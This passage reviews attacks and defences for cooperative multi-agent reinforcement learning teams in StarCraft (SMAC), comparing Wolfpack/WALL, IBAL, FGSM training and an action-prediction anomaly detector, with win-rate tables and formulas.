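WALL, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues built to defend against their own Wolfpack attack, does not use beliefs. Wolfpack first forces a bad action on one randomly chosen agent. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates most likely to help that agent. It finds them by estimating how the first forced action would shift each teammate's Q-values, and picks those whose preferences among actions would change most. A transformer predicts how much an attack at each of the coming steps would reduce team value, and Wolfpack favors the steps with the largest predicted loss.

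The team trains with the usual QMIX algorithm, in battles with these interruptions. On 2s3z, the trained team won 92.2% of its battles under the Wolfpack attack, compared with 39.8% for ordinary QMIX. It also won 99.4% of its battles without the attack, slightly more than ordinary QMIX (98.0%). In replays, agents that were not under attack moved up to protect those that were.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that training against attacks on a single agent at a time produced less robust teams on the two maps where they checked. On one of those maps, attacking too many agents at once during training also gave worse results, because the team lost too often to learn anything useful.

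However, the 2s3z tests allowed only eight attacked steps per battle, about four seconds of play. An agent attacked this briefly soon acts normally again, so its teammates need to protect it only for a moment. A team that has learned to do this may not know how to win when the attacker misleads a Stalker for the whole battle.

### Training for teammates who are no help

The interaction-breaking method of May 2026 (IBAL) comes closer to that problem. Lee, Kang and colleagues split the team into two groups at the start of each training battle and then cut the connection between them. They measure the connection by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

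$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The training attack finds the parts of each agent's observation that depend most on what the other group does, and sets them to zero. It also replaces actions in the smaller group with ones that have as little influence as possible on the other group. In the battles they analyzed, those actions were retreats.

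On 2s3z, the smaller group has at most one member. With the settings for this map, the attack replaces that agent's action at every step and hides 32 numbers from it, the same number that an observation uses to describe four teammates. It also hides the lone agent from the others. So in about half of the training battles, four agents have to fight while a fifth withdraws and disappears from their observations, which is very similar to what the misled Stalker does to its team.

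Lee, Kang and colleagues trained several kinds of QMIX team for ten million steps and tested them all on the same attacks. These are the win rates on 2s3z, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97.6% | 58.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| FGSM | 96.5% | 95.7% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| ATLA | 96.6% | 89.7% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
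| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 76.7% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| WALL | 98.9% | 86.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| IBAL | 99.5% | 89.8% | 78.7% | 81.7% |

At each step, the FGSM attack here changed the observations of one randomly chosen agent, by at most 0.1 per input. In the last column, a randomly chosen unit took no part in the battle.

IBAL did not reduce performance in games without an attack on any of the six SMAC maps in the study. It needs extra computation and some tuning, since groups that are too large make the training battles too hard, as in WALL. It did less well when the armies varied. On three SMACv2 maps with five units a side, IBAL teams won 33% to 50% of their battles under the interaction-breaking attack, compared with 5% to 11% for ordinary QMIX. Without an attack they won 52% to 78%, more than any other team in the comparison.

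### Protecting the victim or managing without it

FGSM training makes the victim's network harder to fool, and it gave the best protection against FGSM on 2s3z. But the same teams won only 1% of their battles when a unit was missing. If an attack still succeeds and the Stalker leaves, its teammates do about as badly as if they had never been trained against attacks. IBAL teams did slightly worse under FGSM but won more than 80% of their battles with a unit missing.

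This also weakens one explanation for the original defeats, that four units lack the firepower to beat five. The missing unit could be a Stalker or a Zealot. If each of the five units was equally likely to be disabled, a Stalker was missing in 40% of the battles. Even if IBAL lost only when a Stalker was missing, it would still have won 54% of those battles.

The evidence therefore favors teaching the teammates to win without the victim, at least against an attacker who can make large changes. If the attacker can make only small changes, the case for protecting the network is stronger. However, a hostile unit is more dangerous than a disabled one because it may lure its teammates away. The interaction-breaking attack does make a unit act against its team, but IBAL trained on that attack. Some teams are also too small to win reliably without one unit. On 3m, where two Marines had to beat three,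 IBAL won only 25% of games.

Combining the two approaches may not be simple. When Lee, Kang and colleagues replaced IBAL's zeros with FGSM changes to the same inputs, the win rate fell from 88.4% to 38.5% on 8m and from 88.7% to 77.6% on MMM, a map with mixed units and a healer. Training with false information about a teammate seems to prepare agents poorly for having no information, or no teammate.

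None of these studies reports a test against the full attack on 2s3z, with one fixed victim, learned target actions and large changes to its observation:

- PA-AD had learned target actions, but it attacked every agent and made only small changes.
- The FGSM tests of WALL and IBAL switched victims at random and had no target actions.
- Li and colleagues' noise tests had a fixed victim and allowed large changes. They cite Lin and colleagues for this attack but describe it only as bounded adversarial noise, which leaves open how they chose the target actions, if there were any.
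- Chen and colleagues' re-run of the 2020 attack, which ROMANCE did little to resist, had a fixed victim but an unstated rule for choosing targets.

Li and colleagues' test, in which a hostile policy controls an agent directly, is a reasonable substitute for an attack on its observations. On 2s3z, controlling the Stalker directly did slightly more harm than altering its observations, so a team that can withstand direct control should also withstand altered observations. For EIR-MAPPO, the evidence from this test comes from a single, easier map. Nobody seems to have tested an IBAL team against a learned hostile policy, which would be the most informative next experiment.

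### Watching for unlikely actions

A team could also look for signs of an attack during the battle. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) gave each agent a recurrent network that predicts its teammates' next actions from the agent's own observations. The networks learn this during normal cooperative training, so they need no examples of attacks. The method is close to Lin and colleagues' first proposal, but it uses predicted actions instead of estimated values.

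The prediction is a probability for each action. The detector compares it with what the teammate actually does and computes a normality score. A simple score of this kind, averaged over the last $w$ steps, is

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\hat{p}_t(a_t)}{\max_a \hat{p}_t(a)},$$

where $\hat{p}_t(a_t)$ is the predicted probability of the action the teammate took. The score is zero if the teammate always does the likeliest thing, and it falls with every surprise. An alarm goes off when it drops below a threshold.

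Suppose the network assigns probability 0.8 to a Stalker attacking and 0.05 to it walking west. Walking west then contributes $\log(0.05/0.8) = -2.8$. If normal play averages −0.2 and the threshold is −1, a Stalker that walks west at every step soon triggers the alarm. One that walks west at a quarter of its steps averages about −0.84 and goes undetected. This gap is serious because in Liu and colleagues' tests, interfering with a quarter of one Marine's steps was enough to make its team lose most battles. A lower threshold would miss more attacks, and a higher one would raise false alarms whenever an uncompromised agent did something unusual for a good reason.

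An attacker who knows about the detector can plan around it. Kazari and colleagues trained such an attacker to find the most harmful behavior that keeps the detector's score in the normal range. They report that the detector still limits the damage, because the attacker has to avoid more harmful behavior that would look abnormal. Chen and colleagues' AdapAM, which spreads its interference over several units, was harder to detect than the 2020 attack in all their tests.

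The detector uses only actions, so it cannot distinguish a false observation from a broken motor or a mistake by the policy. It also misses false observations that leave the action unchanged, though these do no immediate harm.

A more practical difficulty on SMAC is that teammates receive only zeros for the misled Stalker once it is out of view. They also don't normally observe one another's actions, so they would have to infer them from movement or receive them over a separate channel. A central monitor that records every unit's actions would avoid both problems, if the system has one.

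Even after an alarm, the team still has to respond. If an ordinary QMIX team correctly identified the Stalker as hostile, its other four agents would have to fight without it, which they have never learned to do. Training like IBAL's would give them some preparation. The team could also switch the Stalker to an open-loop policy like those of Ellis and colleagues, which would leave the attacker nothing to alter. Nobody appears to have tried this as a defence.
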